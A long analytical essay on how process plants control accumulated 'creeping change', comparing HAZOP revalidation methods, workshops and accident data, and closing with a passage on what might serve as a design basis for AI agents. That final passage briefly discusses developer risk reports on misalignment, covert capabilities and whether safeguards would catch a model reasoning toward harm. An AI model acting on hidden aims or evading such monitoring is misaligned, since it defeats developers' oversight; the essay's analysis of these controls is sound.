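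The employer then has to resolve the recommendations promptly, record how it resolved them, set a schedule and tell the workers affected. None should still be open when the next team meets five years later, but Bridges and colleagues report that some are, and that teams sometimes make the same recommendation again. Carrying out a recommendation also changes the plant. If staff do this without an MOC review, the next team has to treat the result as an uncontrolled change, which can add to the site's creeping change.

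### How an Update can miss what a Redo finds

The heated vessel from the discussion of design limits shows the difference. Its relief valve can release 20 tonnes of vapour an hour. The site raised the feed from 80 to 95 tonnes an hour and switched to an oil of which 24% boils, up from 20%. Suppose each change had its own MOC review and neither reviewer knew of the other proposal.

Five years later, a team carries out an Update. According to the old worksheet, if somebody closes the vapour outlet, the relief valve protects the vessel at any feed up to 100 tonnes an hour. The team opens the file on the higher feed, sees that 95 is below 100, and leaves the entry alone. In the file on the lighter oil it finds a calculation, 80 × 0.24 = 19.2, which is below 20, so it leaves the entry alone again. The team has checked both changes against the study but has repeated both reviewers' mistake, because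 it took the changes as the reviewers had presented them.

A Redo team writes each entry anew from current drawings and operating data. It applies "more" to the pressure in the vessel and records the closed outlet as a cause. It must then say whether the relief valve is large enough for the plant as it runs today, so somebody multiplies today's feed by the figure for today's oil, 95 × 0.24, and gets 22.8.

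The Redo does not guarantee this. A tired team could copy "adequate up to 100 tonnes an hour" from the valve's data sheet and move on. A good Update could also catch the problem. Bridges and colleagues say the revalidation team must consider the combined effect of changes, because each MOC team considered only its own change.

A revalidation team cannot discuss every combination of changes. Irving Oil's refinery generated about 500 MOCs a quarter, or 10,000 in five years. If a refinery like that had 25 units, each with its own study, a team would face 400 changes. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take 67 hours, or about 13 of the five-hour meeting days that Bridges and colleagues assume, but 400 changes make 79,800 pairs. Sorting the changes by the safeguard they affect makes the task manageable. If the 400 changes were spread over 80 safeguards, the team would have 80 groups of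 about five, and the higher feed and the lighter oil would both appear under the relief valve. Sorting them this way only works if somebody realises that a purchasing decision affects a relief valve, which again requires a written design basis.

### What a Redo costs

A Redo takes about as long as the initial study. Bridges and colleagues estimate that an Update takes roughly two-thirds of that time and an evergreen revalidation about a tenth. If the initial study took 900 person-hours, a Redo would take about 900, an Update 600 and an evergreen revalidation 90. The evergreen figure does not include the many hours the site has already spent amending the study after each change.

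On these figures, an Update saves only a third of the hours. A site that alternated between the two would spend an average of 750 hours per cycle, a quarter more than if it always chose an Update, but it would re-examine every assumption at least once every ten years.

Besides the person-hours, a Redo needs specialists who are often the same people who review MOCs, and at Irving they were already overloaded. It also depends on current drawings and procedures, so a site with poor drawings has to correct them first. That work is worth doing anyway, but a team doing an Update may never discover that the drawings are wrong, which can make an Update look like much less work than it really is.

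### Fewer findings each time

People who run these studies often say that each repeat HAZOP of a plant finds fewer significant risks than the one before. There is little evidence to test this. Bridges and colleagues base their paper on more than 300 revalidations, and mention thousands carried out by their firm's staff, but they do not report how many new hazards the teams found or whether Redos found more than Updates. Their paper is good evidence of how experienced consultants carry out revalidations, but it provides little evidence of how well revalidations work.

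Even reliable counts would be hard to interpret, because the same counts can fit very different numbers of remaining hazards. If three successive studies find 20, 10 and 5 significant hazards, the plant may have begun with 40, and each team found half of those remaining, which leaves 5. Or it may have begun with 100, and the teams found 20 of 100, then 10 of 80, then 5 of 70 as they grew bored or relied more heavily on the old worksheets, which leaves 65.

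Both versions also assume that the plant does not change. If changes introduce six new hazards in every five-year period, and each team finds half of the hazards present, the findings will settle at about six per study. So if a team finds almost nothing new on a plant that has had hundreds of changes since the last study, it is more likely that the team is tired or working from the wrong records than that the plant has almost nothing wrong.

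A site can test this by counting how many incidents the earlier study had described, which the team already checks for each one. If the study had described 11 of the last 12, a short list of new findings is fairly reassuring. If it had described only five, the list is short because the team is missing hazards. One weakness of the test is that most incidents are minor, and a study may be better at predicting small leaks than explosions.

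A stronger test is to have two teams study the same section separately and compare their lists. Suppose that one finds 12 hazards and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so it has probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 hazards, so about four remain. If they had found only two in common, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still to find. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. Doing this for a whole plant would double the cost, but one section would be enough to show whether the usual team is still searching thoroughly. A site can also ask different questions, as in workshops such as CCHAZID.

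### The rules at the end of 2026

The five-year requirement is secure for now. OSHA restated it in a paperwork filing in January 2026, and the EPA has not proposed to change it. The EPA does want to change much of what it added around the hazard analysis in 2024.

According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency issued new accident-prevention requirements in 2017, but most never took effect. It rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes to undo most of the 2024 prevention measures. The table shows the parts of the proposal that concern hazard analyses and audits, as EPA's *Fact Sheet* describes them.

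| Requirement added in 2024 | Proposal of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refineries and chemical plants must consider safer technologies and alternatives | Require this only for newly built processes |
| The hazard analysis must identify gaps between the plant and current engineering standards | Remove |
| Detailed wording on natural hazards, loss of power and the siting of the plant | Remove |
| Employers must give written reasons for declining certain recommendations | Remove |
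| Employers must consult workers about recommendations from hazard analyses, audits and investigations | Remove |
| An outside auditor must check compliance after an accident | Remove, or require only after two accidents in five years, with the rule expiring after ten years |

The EPA argues that the 2024 measures duplicate other rules and that no specific data show they reduce accidental releases. It estimates savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year across roughly 11,500 facilities.

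The comment period closed in May with about 31,000 comments. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, published by the law firm Spencer Fane in 2026, predicted a final rule late that year, but none had appeared by early December. The 2024 rule remains in force until a new one is issued, although some of its deadlines, including the one for consulting workers, are not until May 2027.

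Losing the outside audits would have a limited effect on how well plants catch creeping change. Employers would still have to audit their own compliance with OSHA's standard every three years, and both internal and outside auditors mainly check whether the company followed the rules. A plant can revalidate on time, with a qualified team and complete paperwork, and still have a relief valve that is too small. An outside auditor would be more likely to report the valve, but the 2024 rule requires an outside audit only after an accident.

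Losing the comparison with current engineering standards matters more, because without it an Update gives the team no reference point outside the plant's own history. Good companies will probably continue to make the comparison, but those that rely on old worksheets would benefit most from being required to make it.

The written reasons for declining a recommendation could help too, because they are often assumptions about the plant. Suppose a team recommends backup power for a tank's alarm pump controls, and a manager declines because an operator has ten minutes to close the valve by hand. Someone later changes the alarm setting, which leaves the operator only five minutes. If the manager's reason is on file, the next team can see that it no longer holds. The proposal would leave some record, since employers must still document how they resolve each recommendation, but the next team would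 learn very little from "declined" alone.

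## Studies designed to find creeping change

A revalidation team works mainly from documents, so it can miss changes that nobody wrote down. Creeping-change hazard identification (CCHAZID) relies more on memory. A team meets for a day or so, goes through a list of keywords and asks the people who run the plant what has changed. Its main targets are what Goff and Holroyd, who developed the method, call "unknown knowns", meaning things the company ought to be aware of but has overlooked. They intended it as a quick screening exercise to find neglected areas for specialists to examine later, not as a replacement for conventional hazard studies.

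### How a workshop runs

The organisers first choose a scope, which can be a whole site, a section of plant, one piece of equipment or a single safeguard. When the scope is small, Goff and Holroyd recommend discussing the whole site before the item, presumably because some causes of creeping change, such as the loss of experienced staff, lie outside the item.

The team includes engineers from each relevant discipline, managers, and operators and maintenance workers who know the plant's condition first-hand, so it is larger than a usual hazard study team. The leader should be at least partly independent of the plant, and another person takes notes. Operators may be reluctant to criticise the site in front of their managers, so the leader has to promise confidentiality and make sure that nobody suffers for raising awkward subjects.

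After a short briefing on creeping change, the leader works through keywords on equipment, process, workforce and ageing. A single word is enough to start a discussion of some changes, while others need a question. The leader also has prompts that participants do not see, to steer the discussion when needed. The table paraphrases some prompts from a list that the energy company E.ON adapted for its own sites, which Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*.

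| Subject | Sample prompts |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Has anyone fitted a different model or added equipment? |
| Process | Have flows, temperatures, pressures or compositions changed? What share of the alarms do operators ignore? |
| Workforce | Has the site lost knowledge as staff left? Is it getting harder to get things done? |
| Ageing | Does some equipment need more work than the rest? How old is the pipework? |
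| Leaks | Are leaks increasing? Does anyone record them? |
| Past changes | Are changes concentrated in one system? Are the drawings up to date? |

The note-taker records each change, the problems it could cause and the safeguards that might help. Any action gets a priority, a deadline and a named person to carry it out.

### The Centrica pilots

Goff and Holroyd tested the method at three sites belonging to Centrica, a British energy company. The first was a gas-fired power station, a simple site with few changes. The team spent half a day on the whole station and half a day on the steam dump, which disposes of surplus steam. A change in how the station ran had taken the steam dump outside its design basis. The station now used it more often than its designers had intended, so it was ageing and starting to give trouble.

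At an onshore gas terminal, the team spent a full day on one module because the site was complicated and had changed extensively. Engineers had recently updated its HAZOP, and the team found fewer potential problems than at the other sites. The problems it did find came from changes the site had recently made to solve other problems. People tend to look less critically at a change meant to improve safety. A HAZOP team can also apply every guideword to flow, pressure and level without asking whether the operators need training on a new system.

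The third pilot covered an entire offshore gas storage facility in one day. The operators and maintenance workers could not leave the platform, but one offshore manager joined for the afternoon and contributed a lot of information that nobody else had.

Across the three sites, the teams found outdated drawings, unmet training needs, weak succession planning and some equipment faults. One study had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post. A new design had gone ahead without advice on human factors, and the procedure for operational risk assessments needed rules on overriding trips. Many of these are weaknesses in how a company keeps track of its plant, and it would take further investigation to find out whether they had created a hazard.

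In the first two pilots, the teams scored some problems for frequency and consequence and multiplied the two scores. Goff and Holroyd then dropped the scoring because it added little. That makes sense, since nobody can estimate how often a problem like weak succession planning will cause an accident. They also found that whole sites and large sections of plant produced better discussions than single items, because a small, simple system has usually had too few changes for them to build up.

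None of the pilots had a comparison group. An ordinary audit, or a meeting of the same people without a set agenda, might also have found the outdated drawings and the stalled study. The gas terminal pilot comes closest to a comparison because it found problems that remained after a recent HAZOP, but a second HAZOP by a fresh team might have found them too. A company could test whether the keywords help by giving two similar teams a day each on the same site, one with the keywords and one without.

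### E.ON's version

E.ON runs a few large energy sites and many small ones. To choose a pilot site, it considered the number of modifications and incidents at each site, the hazards present, and where local staff thought small changes might have built up. One team often looks after several small sites, so E.ON wrote two templates, one for the organisation and one for the individual site. A new maintenance contractor, for example, could affect every site in a region.

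Holroyd and colleagues, who include an E.ON employee, report that the workshop improved communication between departments and exposed gaps in roles and responsibilities. They did not compare it with any other method either.

In one of their examples, heat from a boiler in normal use kept setting off a fire detector, so staff moved the detector further away. The manufacturer had advised on the new position, based on experience at other customers' sites, but the move had not gone through MOC. The workshop team saw that the detector might now miss a real fire. It rated the likelihood of harm to people as high and asked for an independent assessment of whether the detector would still work.

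The team reviewed the previous five years because E.ON thought staff could reliably remember that far back and few of them would have left. E.ON plans to repeat the study every five years. It may also send a yearly questionnaire to operators and managers at high-risk sites to decide whether a site needs its next study early.

Five years is a sensible limit for memory, but some trends are hard to notice in that time. Fuel leaks on the Nimrod rose fourfold in 23 years, or about 6% a year and 35% over five years. Staff who relied on memory might believe that leaks had hardly increased, and so might their successors five years later. Long-term leak records would show the trend, so the prompt about whether anyone records leaks is at least as important as the one about whether they are increasing.

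### The changes E.ON sets aside

E.ON's team asks how the company managed each change. If a change went through MOC, the team assumes the review dealt with the risk and doesn't discuss it further. One site had upgraded the bund around a combined heat and power unit through MOC, so the team recorded the upgrade and moved on. This saves time, and E.ON periodically audits its MOC process. The rule is reasonable for any change that is safe or unsafe by itself.

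The rule excludes accumulated approved changes from the study. At the petrol tank where four approved changes made an overflow sixteen times as likely, the team would record each one as "managed through MOC" and find nothing. It would also exclude the two approvals that each relied on the safeguard the other weakened. Auditing the MOC process would not help, because all six files could be in order.

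E.ON's team did not apply the rule strictly. A waste heat recovery boiler had been through many changes, all under MOC, yet the team rated the risk as medium and asked for the boiler's HAZOP to be revalidated with all the changes included. The team did this in response to a prompt about whether there had been a lot of changes. Such a prompt can therefore bring reviewed changes back into the study.

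This works when many changes are made to one system. It would probably have missed the problem at the heated vessel, where a higher feed rate and a lighter oil together left the relief valve too small. There were only two changes in five years, and one of them was a purchasing decision.

Goff and Holroyd do not tell teams to leave out changes that have already been reviewed. They list MOCs among the types of creeping change, and the Energy Institute recommends the method for plants with "many or compound changes", most of which will have been reviewed if the plant is well run. But Goff and Holroyd do not describe a step for working out how approved changes combine, so a team using the original method could miss the same problems.

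E.ON saves time by setting reviewed changes aside. It could keep most of that saving if the team returned to those changes at the end of the day, sorted them by safeguard, as in a revalidation, and discussed any safeguard that two or more of them affect.

### Delta HAZOP

ExxonMobil's Delta HAZOP relies more on operating data. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes its use at Fawley, Britain's largest refinery and petrochemical complex. Repeated HAZOPs of the same units were finding fewer and fewer significant risks, so the company tried asking what had changed since the last one. Before the meeting, staff collect feed rates, alarm records, equipment failures, near misses and how often each safeguard was needed. The team then compares these with the assumptions in the previous study.

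At one Fawley unit, the team noticed many near-miss reports about high-level alarms on distillation towers. Like the column at Texas City, these towers had relief valves that discharged into the open air. An earlier assessment had rated the risk of overfilling the towers as low.

The most troublesome alarm had sounded 14 times since that assessment, far more often than in earlier years. The site had been short of steam and was cutting off this unit to protect more critical users, which caused two or three unplanned shutdowns a year. Each shutdown meant another start-up, when overfilling was most likely. The alarm was also set within the range of the ordinary level gauge, so operators could easily get used to hearing it. Technicians had once tested the alarm several times a year but now tested it every three or four years, although it had a good record.

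The extra start-ups made an overfill about ten times as likely as the earlier assessment had estimated. The team also decided it could not rely on operators to respond to the alarm during a start-up. It raised the risk to medium, and because the unit had eight similar towers, it recorded eight medium risks. This is strong evidence that a periodic study can find creeping change on a working plant. The problem at Fawley involved the steam supply, the testing schedule and the operators' habits, and a review of only one of these could easily have missed it.

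Kenny reports that Delta HAZOP halves the meeting time but needs more preparation. Fawley's first two studies produced about half as many comments as HAZOPs of similar units would have, but identified more significant risks. The comparison is weak evidence because the units were different and there were only two studies. If the total includes all eight towers, a single discovery accounts for much of it.

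The method also covers approved changes. The team reads the MOC files, looks for interactions and checks whether changes in feed rate or composition have affected the required size of relief valves, which was the problem at the heated vessel. Kenny found that the formal MOC reviews revealed little new risk, and concluded that plants with a mature MOC system manage known changes well. That may be true at Fawley, but a team that accepted each earlier reviewer's reasoning would also find little, and two studies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

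The Institution of Chemical Engineers has since published general guidance based on the method, *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2024). The guidance advises against a Delta HAZOP if the previous HAZOP was poor, important actions remain open, or a serious incident has exposed a hazard the HAZOP missed. Drawings that do not match the plant are another warning sign. These conditions are sensible, but they rule out a Delta HAZOP at many of the plants most likely to have unreviewed changes, and those plants would need a Redo.

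Kenny also acknowledges that a Delta HAZOP misses whatever the previous team missed. Kenny suggests alternating it with a full HAZOP, because this takes less staff time than a full HAZOP every cycle. The Safety Centre allows several Delta HAZOPs in a row if the plant still meets the conditions. Alternating seems safer than running several in a row, since each full HAZOP gives a team a chance to find what earlier teams overlooked.

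The Safety Centre's worked example is an invented plant that adds chlorine to drinking water. Its automatic shutdowns have risen from one a year to five, and the operators have restarted it each time without finding a cause. The team notices that water flow drops at about the same time as each shutdown, and suspects the electrical supply to the pumps. It then discovers that seven years earlier, without an MOC review, the site went from servicing the pumps' electrical controls every year to every four years.

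Trish Kerin, the Safety Centre's director, has also written about cumulative change in *It all adds up…the impact of cumulative changes on safety and production* (2022). In *Delta Force*, an article promoting the new method, Kerin describes a device that activates every two months, though its designers expected it to activate once a year. If overfilling at the first petrol tank also became six times as frequent, overflows would go from one in 10,000 years to one in about 1,700.

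Chemical Processing's *Take The Right Steps With Hazard Assessments* states that even a Redo would not detect that a trip has begun activating more often. This is too strong, because a good Redo team uses current operating data. But the team could easily overlook the increase, because no HAZOP guideword prompts them to ask how often a trip has activated.

### Trend indicators

A site can also follow trends between studies. Gyenes lists 21 measurements from the Safety Centre's earlier guidance, including how often safeguards have to act, how many safeguards fail their tests, how many MOCs on safety-critical equipment are still open, and how many of the planned inspections staff have completed.

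Gyenes applied these in hindsight to the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the refinery fire of 2000. The refinery is the better match. Only seven of its 19 start-up attempts succeeded, and counting them would have shown how much stress the pipework was under. Gyenes treats this count as a measure of demands on safeguards, but an ordinary start-up may not trigger any, so the site might have needed to count start-ups separately.

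The ferry example is less convincing. Captains of earlier ferries could see from the bridge whether the bow doors were open, but a new door design hid them, and the change did not go through MOC. Gyenes suggests that the number of open MOCs would have been a useful indicator, at least indirectly, but a change with no MOC would not have added to that number.

Comparing inspections with the plan has a similar weakness. At the tank with four approved changes, technicians tested both trips half as often under a new approved schedule, so they could have completed 100% of the planned tests while the trips became less reliable. Comparing the tests with the interval assumed in the original hazard study would be more useful. The guidance that Gyenes quotes also warns that leading indicators are "not predictive of the future".

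The table gives a rough judgment of how these methods would have done on four cases described earlier.

| Case | CCHAZID | Delta HAZOP | Trend indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at Clairton wash valves with pressurised water | Probably finds it if one of them attends | Finds it if an operator mentions it | Miss it, since nobody counts the washes |
| Tank 912's gauge sticks 14 times | Probably finds it, since E.ON's list asks about unreliable gauges | Finds part of it, since staff logged only some of the faults | Show part of it, for the same reason |
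| Four approved changes to a petrol tank | Original may find them; E.ON's version probably does not | Finds them if the team checks deliveries and test intervals against the old study | Show the extra deliveries but probably not the reduced testing |
| A pipe fitting that somebody installed incorrectly in the 1950s, hidden by insulation | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |

To find the pipe fitting, somebody would have had to remove the insulation and compare the fitting with its specification.

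## Whether these reviews prevent accidents

A review that finds creeping changes is worthwhile only if it makes accidents less likely. There is good evidence that poor control of change contributes to accidents, though nobody knows how often. The evidence that MOC prevents some of these accidents is weaker, and no controlled study appears to have tested whether checks on accumulated change prevent additional ones.

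### How often poor control of change contributes

Published estimates range from less than 1% to 80%. The lowest, about 0.4%, comes from Laughland's search of eMARS, the European accident database, which found four matching reports out of 891.

Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, found a much higher figure. They started with over 1,000 chemical industry accidents from 1990 to 2015, taken from eMARS and from American, Japanese and German sources. (Their abstract lists the French ARIA database in place of the German one named in their method section.) They kept the 630 accidents they could link to an element of process safety management, such as training or MOC. Of the 1,633 causes they recorded for these accidents, 149 (9.1%) were failures of MOC. MOC ranked sixth, well behind hazard analysis and operating procedures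 at nearly 18% each.

Piong and colleagues call 9.1% the share of accidents related to MOC, but it is the share of causes. If they recorded MOC no more than once per accident, it played a part in 149 of 630 accidents, or about 24%. Those 149 would be under 15% of the original 1,000 or more accidents.

The samples overlap only partly, but the gap between 0.4% and 24% probably comes more from how the accidents were coded. Laughland counted reports that explicitly mentioned MOC, whereas Piong and colleagues judged the causes themselves. They don't report whether two people coding the same accident would have agreed. At Clairton, for example, the CSB did not discuss MOC, but a coder could still reasonably count the switch from steam to pressurised water as an unreviewed change. Almost every accident has some change in its history, so a generous coder can reach a very high figure. Piong and colleagues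 cite an earlier study that traced 80% of large incidents to failures of MOC.

The Joint Research Centre, whose Major Accident Hazards Bureau runs eMARS, attributes a "vast portion" of chemical accidents to failures to screen or analyse a change, but gives no number. About a fifth is plausible. Whatever the share, detailed investigations such as the one at Flixborough have already shown how poor control of change can cause accidents.

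### What the counts leave out

These figures don't give a failure rate for reviews, because accident databases leave out reviewed changes that did no harm. In an invented example, a group of sites makes 10,000 reviewed changes, which lead to ten accidents, and 1,000 unreviewed changes, which lead to five. The accident rate is 1 in 1,000 for reviewed changes and 1 in 200 for unreviewed ones. But reviews would look useless from the database alone, because two-thirds of its accidents involve a reviewed change.

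Even those two rates would not show whether reviews prevent accidents. Sites tend to review their riskier changes, which makes reviews look less effective than they are. Sites that review nearly everything probably also maintain their equipment well, which makes reviews look more effective.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of change. Of the 149 MOC failures, Piong and colleagues attributed 68 to requested changes, such as new equipment or higher output, and only eight to organisational changes. Yet Clarke considers hardware changes the easiest to control, and has found at least a partial process for them at most sites. Hardware changes may account for the most failures simply because sites make them so often. Investigators may also be more likely to notice new equipment than a loss of staff.

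### Before and after the rules

Regulators introduced MOC as part of a package that included hazard analysis, training and maintenance, so a study of the rules cannot easily isolate its effect.

Some evidence from the 1990s supports the package. EHS Today's *Process Safety* quotes a 1998 study by the insurance broker J&H Marsh & McLennan, which found a "sharp drop" in the number and cost of large property losses in the oil and chemical industries from 1992 to 1996. The broker thought process safety programmes had "very likely" contributed. OSHA issued its standard in 1992, so the timing fits, although employers had until 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses. Five years is also a short period for judging large losses, because a few events can dominate the total. In EPA data for 2014 to 2023, six of the 43 refineries that used hydrofluoric acid accounted for 89% of the group's accident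 costs.

Comparing sites avoids some of these problems. South Korea introduced its process safety system in 1996 and grades how well companies carry it out. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the Process Safety Management System* (2023) set out to relate those grades to 130 major accidents. The approach is promising, but it also needs the number of accident-free sites in each grade. If most sites have low grades, most accidents will happen at those sites even if the grades are unrelated to accident risk.

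Another possible comparison is between American sites where the EPA requires MOC ("Program 3") and sites where it doesn't ("Program 2"), which are often smaller and simpler. But the EPA put the more hazardous processes in Program 3, so those sites could easily have more accidents even if MOC prevents some. *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, which looked for links between site characteristics and American accidents from 1995 to 1999, faced the same difficulty, because regulators apply the strictest rules where they expect the most accidents.

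The EPA has also changed its position on what state accident rates show. New Jersey requires companies to consider safer technologies. In 2019 the EPA argued that such requirements did not work, because accident rates in places that had them were no lower than the national rate. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The later view is sounder. If a rule halved an average of one accident a year, the state would expect about five accidents in ten years instead of ten. But a state whose average stayed at one a year would still have a 7% chance of recording five or fewer.

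An effect of MOC would be hard to see even in national figures. The EPA counted 81 accidents in 2023 among about 11,500 facilities, or one per facility every 142 years, so no site can judge its MOC system by its own accident record. Suppose that failures of MOC contribute to 24% of accidents and that better reviews would prevent half of those:

81 × 0.24 × 0.5 ≈ 10 fewer accidents a year

A yearly count of about 80 typically varies by around nine through chance alone, so one year's figures could hide the whole improvement.

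### Recent American figures

In the summer of 2026, several outlets reported a sharp rise in serious chemical accidents. The figures came from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group of current and former government employees that opposes the EPA's proposed cuts to its accident rules. PEER had counted the reports that companies must file with the CSB. The EPA responded that its own data showed accidents had "unequivocally declined", according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. The coatings-industry magazine PCI then did its own count of the CSB's data for *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) and found slightly more accidents than PEER had.

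| What the figures count | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents under the EPA's programme | 147 (2014) | 81 (2023) | −45% |
| Releases reported to the CSB, PEER's count | 83 (2021) | 131 (2025) | +58% |
| Those with a death or serious injury, PEER's count | 60 (2021) | 89 (2025) | +48% |
| Those with a death or serious injury, PCI's count | 60 (2021) | 91 (2025) | +52% |

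Both trends can be real, because the periods overlap by only three years and the two agencies count different things. The EPA covers facilities that hold listed substances above set amounts. The CSB covers a wider range of sites, but only releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. PCI notes that the CSB's data do not identify which releases happened at sites in the EPA's programme. The advocacy group Coming Clean, which tracks hazardous chemical incidents more broadly, counts about five a week, according to The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* (2026). That is about twice the CSB's rate for 2025.

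The rise in the CSB's figures is too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. Companies have had to file these reports only since March 2020, so more of them may have learned to comply. Industrial activity may have been unusually low in 2021 because of the pandemic. PEER blames ageing plants, which is plausible, but ageing would be more likely to produce a gradual rise. The New Lede reports that accidents with injuries or deaths rose more than 20% in the last year, which means at least half of the four-year increase came in 2025.

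The share of releases with a death or serious injury fell only from 72% to 68%, so better reporting of minor accidents cannot explain much of the rise. Better reporting of all accidents, including serious ones, could still explain much of it. Yearly counts of fatal accidents would help test this, since companies are least likely to overlook a death.

The decline in accidents that the EPA reports remains after adjusting for the fall in registered facilities, from 12,396 to 11,510. Accidents per 1,000 facilities fell 41%, from 11.9 to 7.0. The exact rates are uncertain, because elsewhere in its proposal the EPA gives the same accident counts, 147 and 81, for Program 3 sites alone. The EPA concludes that its older rules were already working. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the decline came before the main provisions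 of the 2024 rule took effect, but this does little to answer the EPA, which argues that those provisions were unnecessary. PEER's Jeff Ruch makes the better objection that the EPA has no data showing companies' prevention programmes caused the decline.

The federal MOC requirement stayed the same throughout both periods, which is the most important fact for judging MOC. Companies may have become more or less careful about following it, but neither set of figures measures that.

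### Checks on accumulated change

The evidence for periodic checks is a handful of cases. In the most persuasive one, ExxonMobil discovered that the towers at its Fawley refinery had become much more likely to overfill. This finding reduced the risk if the refinery acted on it, but nobody can say whether an accident would otherwise have happened. The CCHAZID pilots are weaker evidence because they had no comparison group.

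The refinery fire in 2000 happened despite a reassuring safety report, which is a reason not to rely on such checks. Gyenes reports that the company had also reviewed the unit to find out why it ran so badly, but never properly implemented or communicated the findings. This failure is common. OSHA's refinery inspections led to 52 citations for not addressing the findings of a hazard analysis, more than for having no working MOC procedure, according to figures Laughland reproduces. If a check finds half of the accumulated hazards and the site corrects 70% of those, the site removes only 35% of the total.

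A controlled study would be possible if it measured something more common than accidents. A company with many similar sites could introduce the checks in random order over several years. Before the last sites began, independent engineers could visit a sample of sites with and without the checks and count the safeguards whose design assumptions no longer held. A lower count at the sites with checks would be much better evidence than exists now, though it would not prove that those sites would have fewer accidents.

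### Paperwork or useful questions

Critics of MOC say it turns into form-filling, and many sites do have trouble with the forms. More than half of the MOC citations in OSHA's refinery programme were for something other than lacking a working procedure. Laughland also describes audits and similar reviews that the engineering consultancy ABB carried out at five sites. A refinery needed a time limit for temporary changes and a formal way to close out an MOC. A power station needed to start citing its existing hazard studies in its MOC files. If the files don't cite those studies, a reviewer could easily approve a change without knowing which safeguards the study team had relied on.

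These five sites may be worse than average, since two had the work done after an insurer raised concerns and one after a serious incident. The findings are mostly about definitions, forms and tracking, and do not include how many hazards the reviewers caught or missed. Laughland mentions a company that cut its uncompleted MOCs from 120 to zero by 2007. The staff may have finished the remaining work on each change, or they may have become quicker at closing files, but we cannot tell which from the number alone.

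A strong argument for reviews is that they make somebody ask a question nobody would otherwise ask, such as whether anyone at Flixborough had calculated the strength of the bent pipe. But this depends on the reviewer expecting a real answer. The Joint Research Centre warns that sites with MOC procedures can still be vulnerable if they apply them incompletely or leave out some kinds of change.

A site could learn more by recording how often a review leads someone to alter or withdraw a proposal. If reviewers approve 500 changes in a row without altering any, they are probably only signing forms. But a low figure could also mean the reviews are working well, because engineers who expect hard questions prepare better proposals. To tell the difference, the site could give its reviewers some old or invented proposals with known hazards, such as a higher feed rate for a vessel that has just switched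 to a lighter oil, and count how many of the hazards they catch.

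## Whether an AI product has a design basis

A site can test its reviewers with a hazardous proposal only if somebody has written down the plant's limits, such as how much vapour a relief valve can release. Anyone checking how much an AI product has changed over many releases needs a similar reference, but it is not obvious what that would be.

The products discussed here are assistants and agents built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Its developer can change the model, the tools, the standing instructions, and the permissions for what the agent may do without asking. An engineer who replaces a pump can usually assume that the rest of the plant is unchanged, whereas an agent's developer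 may replace the model, on which everything else depends, several times a year.

### Documents that might serve

The table gives a rough judgment of how well the main candidates meet the properties of a usable design basis. Developers already write the first three, at least in part. The last comes from the automated vehicle field.

| Document | Written down | Sets limits | Tied to safeguards | Kept current |
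|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | Yes | On conduct, with few numbers | Rarely | Revised occasionally |
| System card | Yes | Mostly records test results | Partly | A new one for each major release |
| Risk report or safety case | Yes, with redactions | Partly | Yes | Every few months |
| Operating domain | If somebody writes one | Yes | If its author makes the link | Depends on the operator |

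OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a behaviour specification called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic mostly explains the values it wants Claude to have and leaves Claude to apply them, but it also absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Such a document is closer to a plant's operating procedures than to its design basis, because an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions stays the same whether the agent can only draft emails or can also move money.

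OpenAI came closer to a design basis in September 2025, when it added a rule that agents should act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals an agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause (such as spending money) and when it must stop for approval. It also sets a time when the agent stops unless the user renews the scope, like the expiry date on a temporary change. These are the right kind of bounds, but they apply to one task at a time, so they don't give the company a fixed reference for the product.

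When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had ten business days of access, tested the model on five tasks and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026). Results like these are useful, but they resemble the test record for a new pump, which gives the pressure the pump produced but not the pressure at which the pipe downstream would burst.

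Readers often have to look elsewhere for the reasoning. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and referred readers to its August risk report for why it no longer said "very low". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on aims or reasoning its developer would reject.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the best existing candidate for a design basis. It bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, much as a safety case would. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving visible signs. Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, part of the case for Claim 5 is that a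 model would have to reason at length about a harmful act, so Anthropic would probably catch it at least once.

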